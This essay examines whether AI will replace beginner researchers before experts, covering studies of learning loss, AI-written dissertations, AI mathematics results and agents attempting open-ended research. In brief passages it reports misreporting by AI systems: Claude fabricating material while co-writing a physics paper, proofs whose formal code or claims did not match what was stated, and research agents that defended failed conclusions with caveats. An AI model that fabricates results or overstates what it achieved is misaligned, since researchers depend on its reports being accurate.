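| Autor and colleagues | Specialised patent tool | Three months |
| Budzyń and colleagues | System that detects growths on video | Up to three months |
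| Strömberg and colleagues | Doubao, DeepSeek and other chatbots | Up to two years or more |

None of these studies tested the AI systems of late 2026. The trials with better results are mostly recent, but they also involved adults and different tasks, so the newer models may not be the reason. In the best comparison over time, by Strömberg and colleagues, the exam loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. It shrank in the same way for a fixed group of early users. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils or teachers were adapting, though the tools also improved.

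Newer systems could be worse for learning at work. Shen and Tamkin's programmers used GPT-4o in a chat window, so they still had to decide what to ask and what to do with the reply. An AI agent can now write the code, run it and fix the errors by itself. Beginners then don't work through the errors that the control group seems to have learned from, unless they stop to study what the agent did.

### From one session to a decade

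Suppose the programming result held throughout a career's training, so that someone who would otherwise need 8 years to become an expert learned a quarter less from each project with AI. If she completed projects at the same rate, she would need roughly 8 ÷ 0.75 years, or about 10 years and 8 months. To finish in 8 years, she would have to complete a third more projects. Shen and Tamkin found no reliable gain in speed, but other studies of programmers have found large ones. Cui and colleagues, whom they cite, measured a rise in output of about 26%, which would make up most of the loss.

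This assumes that the loss on each project stays the same. It could grow, because someone who never understood the basics learns less from harder work later. It could also shrink, as people meet the same idea again and come to understand it. In the Chinese monthly exams, which test recent material, the loss grew for about six months and then levelled off. That fits neither pattern well, and looks as if pupils were learning a fairly constant share less of each new topic. Two years of school exams are weak evidence about ten years in a profession, where people can choose to study what they missed.

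If AI always does the part of the work that teaches judgement, some people might never become experts, however long they work, which would be worse than a longer training lag. These studies can't confirm or rule out that possibility, because their tests had known answers, from Trio's concepts to adenomas on a screen. Expert researchers often have to decide whether a result is wrong when nobody knows the right answer, and a one-hour test can't measure what someone learns from ten years of practice at that.

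The tests also measure how well people work without AI, which future experts may rarely need to do. In the plateau scenario, experts work with AI and must notice when it is wrong. A more useful trial would randomly vary how much routine work trainees hand over to AI for a year or two, then give them all a full set of AI tools and some AI-written analyses with planted errors. Trainees who had handed over most of their work might miss more errors. If they caught as many as the other trainees, much of the worry about AI and learning would be misplaced, even if they did badly in exams without AI.

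## What is happening to the training of scientists?

A doctoral student learns research by doing it for several years under an experienced researcher. Most days she writes analysis code, removes faulty measurements from a data set, repeats a failed experiment or redrafts a chapter. In The Conversation's *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research*, a computer security researcher calls doctoral students the engine room of research, but adds that the work teaches them to ask the right questions, criticise findings and take responsibility for results.

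Cleaning data shows a student how her instruments go wrong. A student who has traced a month of strange readings to a single detector will suspect the same fault in someone else's discovery. Writing the code herself makes her choose each step of the analysis, so she knows which choices the result depends on. Failed experiments give her practice at telling a wrong idea from a badly run test. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) argue in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* that researchers often discover the flaws in their logic and methods when they have to write up their work.

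Much of this is what experienced scientists believe about their own training, and they could be wrong about which parts mattered. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* raises the possibility that explaining an idea to a chatbot keeps much of the benefit of writing, because the scientist still has to put her reasoning into words. The experiments on programmers and school pupils suggest that people learn less when they hand over a whole task to AI, but none followed anyone through a doctorate.

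Doctoral students also spend less time with their supervisors than the word "apprenticeship" implies. In a survey by Nature Portfolio (2025), 273 of the 568 doctoral students studying in the United States had less than an hour a week with their supervisor. These students must learn mostly from the work itself, so they have more to lose if AI does it for them. They could also gain more from an AI that answers questions they would otherwise be stuck on until the next meeting.

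### Which parts of the apprenticeship can AI do?

The security researcher in The Conversation used AI for a project that would normally have gone to a doctoral student. ChatGPT helped work out the mathematical ideas. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, translated them into a form that a proof-checking program could verify, and both systems wrote software to show that the ideas worked in practice. The project took the equivalent of six weeks of full-time work, compared with an estimated year or more for a supervised student. The researcher learned about as much as usual, but no student gained research experience from the project.

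Scientists in general use AI for much the same tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists use Google's Gemini for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. The scientists it surveyed said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, though people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. OpenAI and Google produced these studies about their own products.

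Laboratory bench work is safer from automation for now, because robots still can't do many of the delicate manual tasks. A biologist in training can still expect many failed experiments, but a student whose whole project runs on a computer could hand nearly all of the routine work to AI.

### Are laboratories taking on fewer beginners?

*AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk* (2026), an article in Nature, draws on interviews with more than 40 researchers who use AI. Many said demand was already falling for people who write code or do basic data analysis. Those jobs often go to doctoral students and to postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after their doctorates. Hannah Wayment-Steele, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, would gladly have hired a research programmer five years ago but no longer sees the need, according to an account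 of the interviews in Politis, a Cypriot newspaper.

Nanshu Lu, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Nature that laboratories there had become much more cautious about taking on graduate assistants and postdocs because of uncertain funding and AI. Claus Wilke, a computational biologist at the same university, warned that laboratories that stop training people may get more research per dollar for a while, but he expects the supply of scientists to collapse and science to decline in the long run. His warning assumes that AI will not also take over the senior work. According to Dnevnik.hr's *I znanstvenici osjećaju nelagodu zbog AI-ja*, the economist Anton Korinek is less sure that senior posts are safe and expects purely cognitive roles to disappear first.

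These are the impressions of people who already use AI, and they may not be typical. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026), a feature in Science, reports that American science has also suffered sharp funding cuts and threats to foreign students' visas. Either would reduce the number of students even without AI. If a laboratory loses a grant, takes one fewer student and then uses AI to keep up its output, an outsider can't distinguish it from one that replaced the student with AI.

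Nobody seems to have published a count of doctoral admissions for 2025 and 2026 that separates these causes. Computer science enrolment would be a poor substitute because many of those students want jobs at software companies, so enrolment also depends on hiring there. A better test would be whether laboratories whose grants were secure throughout also took fewer students. If they did, and computational groups cut back more than bench groups, AI would be the likely reason. If only the laboratories that lost money cut back, funding would explain most of the fall.

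In economics, research assistants clean data and run first estimates, often before starting a doctorate. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, examined the acknowledgments in 11,718 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued between 2018 and October 2026. The share thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% afterwards. Among authors who published in both periods, it fell by three to five percentage points.

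It is unclear whether AI caused even this small fall. Outside the bureau's series on statistical methods, the fall was not concentrated where authors disclosed using AI. In the methods series, only 2 of the 28 papers from 2026 thanked an assistant, while 8 disclosed AI use. But that series is small, and Wallsten picked it out after looking at all the series. Papers also appear long after the work is done, so the effects of the newest tools may not show up yet. Still, if AI had already emptied these posts by 2024, the fall should be larger. AI may yet take over more of this work, since Wallsten used Claude to read all the acknowledgments, which is the kind of job an assistant used to do.

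### How much of a dissertation does AI write?

Students who still get a place may do less of the work themselves. Gross and colleagues gathered the dissertations of about 226,000 people, nearly everyone who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an American university between 2019 and May 2026. They ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human or AI writing. They also ran a random sample of complete dissertations to check that an AI-written abstract was a good sign of AI writing in the rest.

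Gross and colleagues found no AI writing in dissertation abstracts from before 2023. The share of abstracts containing AI writing was 1.7% in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026, according to Li Huiyu (2026) in China Science Daily. In mathematics and computer science, the share reached 36%. The AI detector Pangram classified about 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-written. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI, and few universities had a policy that explicitly covered dissertation research.

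False alarms can't explain the rise. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts, and Pangram wrongly flagged one. But it classified about a third of AI-rewritten abstracts in the life and physical sciences as human. If it also missed a third of the AI-written dissertation abstracts, the true share in 2026 would be about 44% (29.4 ÷ 0.667). This estimate is rough because the error rate depended heavily on which language model had rewritten the text. For the same reason, some of the measured trend could come from students switching models.

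The figures don't show how much of their thinking the students handed over to AI. A student may have spent five years on an experiment and then asked AI to turn her notes into good English. Gross and colleagues found more AI writing among students from countries where English is not the main language, which fits that explanation. They also found more at lower-ranked programmes, which it doesn't obviously explain. The philosophy site Daily Nous asked the same team to analyse dissertations in philosophy, where writing is a larger part of the research. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, reports that 11.1% of the 2026 dissertations analysed so far contained AI writing, up from 1.3% in 2024.

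Gross and colleagues then used LinkedIn profiles to see where the graduates went to work. Those with AI-written abstracts were less likely to enter academic research than others from the same programme and year. The link was strongest among people who had also taken their first degree in the United States. According to Li, AI users in that group were 17% less likely to work in academia and 16% more likely to work in industry.

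This difference probably has more to do with who uses AI than with what AI does to them. Gross suggests that students who plan to leave academia are more willing to let AI write, because nobody will judge them on the dissertation. The abstract is also one of the last things students write, often after they have decided what to do next. Even if AI writing caused the whole difference for every kind of student, it would reduce the number of graduates entering academia by only about 5% at the 2026 rate of use (29% × 17%). Universities would probably fill most of those posts with other applicants.

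Evidence from a larger group points the other way. e-mc2.gr's *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* describes a study of 2 million researchers in which junior scientists who used AI were less likely to leave academia and became research leaders nearly a year and a half sooner. But that study covers AI used as a research tool, for instance to find patterns in large data sets, and using it well takes skill. Ambitious students may also adopt it sooner. Neither study shows whether AI made anyone a better or worse scientist.

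Timing also limits what we can learn from the dissertations. An American doctorate usually takes five or six years, so most people who graduated in 2026 started before ChatGPT existed. They learned to code and clean data without AI, then had it for the later part of their training. Most students who have had it from their first day will graduate in 2028 or later.

### Astrophysics

Much of astrophysics is already data analysis and mathematics, so AI can take on most of a beginner's work. In March 2026 the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described supervising Claude through a publishable physics paper in two weeks. He thought the paper would normally take a year, judged Claude to be at the level of a second-year doctoral student and expected it to rival postdocs within another 12 months. Claude repeatedly made things up, so it needed close supervision by someone experienced enough to notice.

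The previous September, a visiting speaker at New York University had gone further, telling an audience of mostly graduate students that nobody needed graduate students any more. While he talked, an AI system called Denario produced papers on the screen behind him. One of the students, Matthew Daunt, thought even the best papers were of little scientific use.

David Hogg, an astrophysicist at the same university, wrote *Why do we do astrophysics?* because of his meeting with Daunt after the lecture. Hogg argues that training students is one of the purposes of the field, and that students are not simply a means of getting results for senior scientists. On this view, an AI that did all their work perfectly would still defeat the purpose. A funder who only wants to know how galaxies form could reject this claim about what astrophysics is for. But that funder would still have to answer Minas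 Karamanis, a postdoc at Berkeley, who argues that the hours a student spends confused build the ability to do original work later, so skipping them deprives the field of future results.

Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, wants to learn the truth about the universe and would use whatever tool finds it fastest. She asked Claude and ChatGPT to solve the equations for a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity, and both failed badly. Claude wrote a paper that looked impressive, but a careful reading showed that it only restated existing ideas. Sokol reports that she would ideally like AI to become just good enough to solve such problems and then stop improving, so that people would still choose the questions and interpret the answers.

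Garraffo is describing a plateau, which might well be ideal for people with her training. Her deputy, Rafael Martínez-Galarza, says he is in a "sweet spot" because he learned to code and to supervise students before AI arrived, so he can use it without trusting it blindly. He also admits that he could turn many of his discussions with students into prompts and get the results much faster, but he isn't sure he wants to. If enough scientists in his position replaced those discussions with prompts, the next generation would lack the experience that lets him use AI safely.

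### Mathematics

Mathematicians have had less time to get used to the idea that AI could affect their work. Early in 2026, Korinek predicted that it would start to do so the following year, according to Liu Xia in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. By the autumn, AI companies had announced a string of research results, and many young mathematicians were rethinking their careers.

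*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. Asked whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months, 69.9% said less likely. The organisers warn against treating the survey as rigorous. It spread through colleagues and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The question also doesn't measure how much anyone's plans changed, so someone who went from 90% sure of staying to 80% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave.

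Even so, it is some of the first direct evidence that beginners may give up because they expect AI to outperform them, whether or not it does. Following the same people for five years would show how many leave.

One respondent's first paper came from a dull calculation that an older student needed to generalise a result from his own previous paper. AI could now do that calculation easily, but the project taught the respondent a lot, and the older student remained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. Another respondent compared the prices a university administrator would see, $2,000 for a professor's AI use or $40,000 a year for a postdoc.

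Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal and uses AI as a collaborator, told Nature that mathematicians who adapt will survive and some may thrive. Several survey respondents thought that people's work would shift from finding proofs to explaining them, which would probably favour good teachers. But Tao has a secure post and decades of practice at judging proofs. Brandenberger and colleagues ran their survey partly because famous mathematicians dominated the debate and had less at stake.

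### Can more papers mean less understanding?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Could AI slow science?* that more output need not mean more progress. The number of papers has grown enormously over the past century, while progress by many measures has held steady or slowed. So something other than the number of papers must be limiting progress, perhaps the time people have to absorb new ideas. Producing papers faster is then like adding lanes to a road when the traffic is waiting at a toll booth. AI could even set a field back by making good predictions from a bad theory. Astronomers who believed the Earth was the centre of the universe added circles to the planets' orbits, and their predictions were good enough to delay a better theory.

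Submissions to Organization Science, a management journal, have risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release while the quality of the writing has fallen, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026). The journal's editors reject most of the additional papers, many at the first screening, but handling them takes time that experienced people might otherwise spend with students. More than 30% of the journal's reviews now involve some AI, and these reviews are harder to read and focus less on data.

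The evidence that AI narrows research is weaker. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) cites an analysis of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times the citations. As a group, though, they studied a nearly 5% narrower range of topics and engaged 22% less with one another's work. A possible explanation offered in the analysis is that AI draws people towards popular problems with large data sets. If so, some of the narrowing would reflect where AI is useful. A 5% fall in range also looks small beside a threefold rise in output.

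Defenders of AI reply that science will gain if it can sort good work from bad, in which case The Transmitter expects more and better research than ever. They add that AI helps people who struggle to write in English, whose good ideas editors may have overlooked. Both replies are reasonable, but the first depends on enough people being able to do the sorting. This is where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument matters most for the plateau scenario, because a field could publish more every year while fewer of its members understood the results, and its publication figures would not show this decline.

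### Could AI increase the demand for researchers?

If AI makes ideas easier to produce, people who can test them become more valuable. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for checking AI's output. They mostly spent the time they saved on more research. One of the young mathematicians thought it equally plausible that universities would need fewer mathematicians or that they would need more to keep up with AI.

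Structural biology offers a precedent. A study that the Nature interviews drew on found that biologists still use laborious imaging methods even though they have AlphaFold2's predictions, particularly for proteins that AlphaFold2 handles badly. The scientists moved to problems where they had an advantage over the software.

This could keep laboratories full of students even during a long plateau, which would remove much of the danger. But a backlog of hypotheses mainly creates bench work, and checking AI's analyses requires someone who can already recognize a wrong one. The new posts might also teach a narrower set of skills. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI to propose what to investigate. A student who spent her doctorate testing such proposals would get plenty of practice with failed experiments but very little in deciding which experiments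 were worth doing.

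## How does AI compare with expert researchers, and would it stop short of them?

AI has surpassed experts at some parts of research but remains well short of them at others. By late 2026, it had helped to prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. Yet when researchers gave AI agents six days to answer an open question in machine learning, the agents wrote papers that expert reviewers rejected outright.

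### Mathematics

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, which come from a well-known list of mathematical questions. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found published solutions that the list's maintainer had missed.

Thirteen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof a day later.

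No person could check a proof this long, but there are good reasons to trust the result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel does the checking, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures people built.

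OpenAI's results cover more of mathematics but are less certain. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one proof and reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

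By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 published results equal about 9% of that number, but the model's success rate is unknown because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. Knowing which kinds of problem the model still can't solve would help show whether AI is stalling.

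Lean also can't check whether a proof answers the question people meant to ask. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code does not match the written proof, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model proved a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the problem excludes. It took people who knew the subject to notice these discrepancies.

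The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will look back on that proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. He may well be right about proving conjectures that someone has already stated. But surpassing experts also means choosing problems better than they do, and this proof doesn't show that AI can do that, because Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859.

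AI may be able to choose problems too. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions it answered. Those questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. OpenAI didn't reply when the magazine asked. Even if the mathematicians are right, finding a question that AI can answer is easier than finding one whose answer will matter to other mathematicians.

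### Open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the rest of a researcher's job. It gave AI agents the central questions from two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use, rented processors and web access. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

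The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, based on small tests. It then argued that no such detector could exist and spent the remaining days defending that conclusion. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

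These are only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence. The team reran one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. But the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited, and OpenAI has since introduced a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol.

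Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve expert collaborators what they expected. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would get a weak acceptance or better, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering, the part of research that beginners usually do, wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

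AI companies' own figures show a similar divide. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's research organisation now uses 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

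Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning. That may be because researchers don't trust the agents with it, or because planning takes few words. A decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, while its code may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI does say that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work. If the ratings are roughly consistent over time, the rise matters more than the level, because it suggests that AI is starting to take on work that requires judgement as well as engineering.

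### Does anything mark the top of the human range?

Long before these systems existed, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI was unlikely to stop near human level. All human brains have nearly the same design, and the difference between a mouse and a human is far larger than the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein, so the human range is short on a scale of all possible minds. There is also no reason for a training method that works at the level of a good student to fail at the level of a great scientist. A system that keeps improving should therefore pass through the human range quickly.

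If AI were equally likely to stall anywhere on the scale of ability, and the human range covered 5% of that scale, the chance of a stall within the human range would be 5%.

The argument's weakness is its choice of scale. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, has pointed out that people with very similar brains differ enormously in what they can do. A few mathematicians prove theorems that thousands of their colleagues could not. If the scale measures performance at tasks, the human range might cover half of it, and the same reasoning would make a stall within that range quite likely.

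For the plateau scenario, the useful measure is how many years AI takes to get from replacing beginners to replacing experts. We can't determine that from brain anatomy or the rarity of genius.

### What happened in chess and Go

Machines don't always pass through the human range of ability quickly. AI Impacts estimated that chess programs needed nearly 50 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, and Go programs more than 30. Programs that sort photographs into categories were much faster, taking about three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

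For much of that time, however, the programs could hardly have replaced anyone. The period comparable to the plateau scenario starts when a machine can do the work of a serious learner. In chess, the program Belle reached master level in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go programs played like strong amateurs by about 2012, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

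In the illustrative field described earlier, where training takes eight years, a gap of four years would do no harm, but a gap of 14 years would leave the field short of experts for the last six. If entry had halved, the field would have lost 300 of its 3,000 experts by the end of the gap. Chess programs improved throughout those 14 years, so a shortage can appear while AI is still improving, if it improves slowly compared with the time people take to train.

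People also remained useful in chess after 1997. In 1998 Kasparov helped start competitions in which each player used a computer, and for some time a person with a chess program could beat the program alone. As programs improved, people added less, and by the late 2010s there was little sign that they added anything. This suggests that human help remained useful for 10 to 20 years, though few tournaments tested this properly.

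The best chess players were not always the best at working with computers. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computers. The amateurs were good at running several programs and deciding which one to trust. If research goes the same way, people who trained by directing AI might be the experts best suited to working with it. But a scientist choosing between two AI-written research plans lacks the common measure the amateurs had, since their programs all searched for a winning move.

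This history is biased towards the narrow-range argument, because a list of tasks on which machines have overtaken people leaves out the tasks on which they haven't, including any where progress has stalled. It may also be a poor guide to how fast AI progresses today, because AI companies spend vastly more than the developers of chess programs did.

### Why might research judgement be harder?

A computer can determine the result of a chess game, and the program Lean can check a proof. A scientist who chooses a research question may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice, and even then a bad result may only mean bad luck. Suppose an AI must learn from 1,000 attempts, each building on the result of the one before. This would take less than a day if each result took a minute, but 2,000 years if each took two years. Developers can run many attempts at the same time, but that doesn't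 help when each attempt depends on what the AI learned from the last.

Experts can grade research without waiting to see what becomes of it, but they disagree with one another. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and that about half of the variation in scores was subjective.

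If half of the variation reflects the quality of the paper and the other half is independent noise, the average score of n committees has this share of its variation due to quality:

n / (n + 1)

One committee's scores are 50% reliable, while the average of four committees is 80% reliable and the average of nine is 90%. Noise therefore makes the feedback several times more expensive, which a rich company can afford. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the committees share, such as a taste for fashionable topics, so an AI trained on their scores would learn that taste along with their judgement.

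AI might provide the grades itself. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agent's own reviewer never accepted either paper, which matched the human verdict. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer can recognise good research or just rejects everything. An easy test would be to give it a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers. A reviewer that reliably recognised good research would give developers the quick feedback they lack, which they could use to train other systems, and this would remove one of the main reasons to expect a stall.

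Another possible obstacle is that language models first learn by predicting human writing, which might limit them to what people already do. This argument is weak for tasks with a clear score. AlphaGo began by copying human games and then overtook every human player by playing against itself. The argument is stronger for research judgement, because so little of it is written down. Published articles describe the approach that worked and leave out most of those that failed, so an AI that learned from them would have seen few examples of a scientist deciding to abandon an approach. That would fit the agents' refusal to start again, although Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause.

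AI companies can collect some of what the articles leave out. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, points out that these companies produce their own examples of how people do AI research. Whenever an OpenAI researcher stops an agent and redirects it, the company could record the correction. The same article reports that Narayanan, who is also on Kirgis's team, thinks the need for real-world data will hold AI back. Both could be right, because a company can record its own programmers more easily than what happens inside a living cell.

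Slow feedback also can't make judgement impossible to learn, since people learn it. A scientist may finish only a few dozen projects in her career. She learns from them partly because a supervisor explains what went wrong, and partly because she already knows a lot about how the world works. An AI that could learn as much from each example would need no more feedback than she does, and it could read the records of thousands of projects.

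### How one missing ability can hold up the rest

Suppose a research project succeeds only if five steps all go right. An AI gets each of the first four right 99% of the time, but gets the fifth, choosing what to try next, right only 20% of the time. It would complete 19% of its projects (0.99⁴ × 0.2). Making it perfect at the first four steps would raise that to only 20%, so years of progress in engineering could leave the amount of research it completes almost unchanged.

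If the AI instead rose from 20% to 60% at choosing what to try next, it would complete 58% of its projects. A plateau of this kind could therefore end suddenly, with little warning in the earlier figures. Employers who had seen no change for five years might conclude that they needed to train people again, only for the AI to improve soon afterwards and make that training unnecessary.

AI can sometimes make up for poor judgement by trying everything. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems without knowing which ones it could solve, because each published result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. A laboratory running 20 three-month experiments at a time would need 50 years to try 4,000, so its scientists have to choose well.

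This is why AI could surpass experts in one field while stalling in another:

| | Mathematics | Machine learning | Cell biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people find out if a result is right | Check the proof, by computer if it is in Lean | Run experiments on computers | Grow cells, treat them and measure what happens |
| Typical time for one attempt | Hours | Hours to weeks | Weeks to years |
| What AI can do | Prove some long-standing conjectures | Nearly all of the engineering | Much of the coding and data analysis |
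| What still needs people | Choosing problems, explaining proofs, checking that the formal statement is the right one | Judging evidence and deciding when to start again | Bench work, choosing experiments and interpreting them |

In mathematics, few false results would get through even with a shortage of experts, provided somebody wrote the proofs in Lean, but mathematicians could still lose their understanding of the results. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, has spared him some technical difficulties in his work, but he doesn't know whether anyone understands it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). A mathematician who only wants to use the result may not mind, but Caraiani does because she thinks the purpose of mathematics is to know both that something is true and why.

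Laboratory sciences have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. If a biologist's AI misreads an experiment, the mistake may go unnoticed until another group fails to repeat the result. The field would still need people who can recognise a suspicious finding, even after AI had taken over the coding and analysis through which many of them learned to do so. Bench work gives biology some protection, so the most exposed fields are those, such as epidemiology and climate science, where researchers work mainly on computers but wait a long time for real-world evidence to test their conclusions.

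AI can move from one column of the table to another when enough data exist. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins because biologists had spent decades measuring them and putting the results in a public database. It could then predict in minutes a shape that might take months to measure. But most questions in biology have no comparable database.

Of all fields, machine learning would most affect how long the plateaus in other fields last, because progress there improves the AI they all use. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from raising well-defined scores, which AI already does well. If most of it comes from raising scores, AI could keep improving without good research judgement, and might acquire that judgement along the way. If companies need new ideas of the kind the agents failed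 to find, their progress still depends on human researchers.

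## How likely is a stall long enough to matter?

AI progress could slow sharply without causing the plateau scenario. The scenario requires progress to slow when AI can replace beginners but not experts, and AI to stay in that range for longer than people take to train, which is eight years in the illustrative field described earlier.

How long a stall lasts depends on its cause. Developers might run out of ideas, so that more computing power and data no longer improve AI's research judgement. They might run out of money, chips or electricity, or companies and governments might stop on purpose. A lack of ideas seems the most likely cause of a stall that lasts a decade, because nobody can predict when someone will have the missing idea, even roughly, as engineers can for the opening of a power station.

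### Do the trends show a slowdown?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent models have improved faster, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

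The pace surprised even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Early in 2026, when the record was about five hours, she forecast it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*).

METR's measurements are much less reliable for the strongest models. In January, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By May, it called any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. With those tasks, a model that had stalled at 20 hours would have looked much like one that was still improving.

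The trend is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

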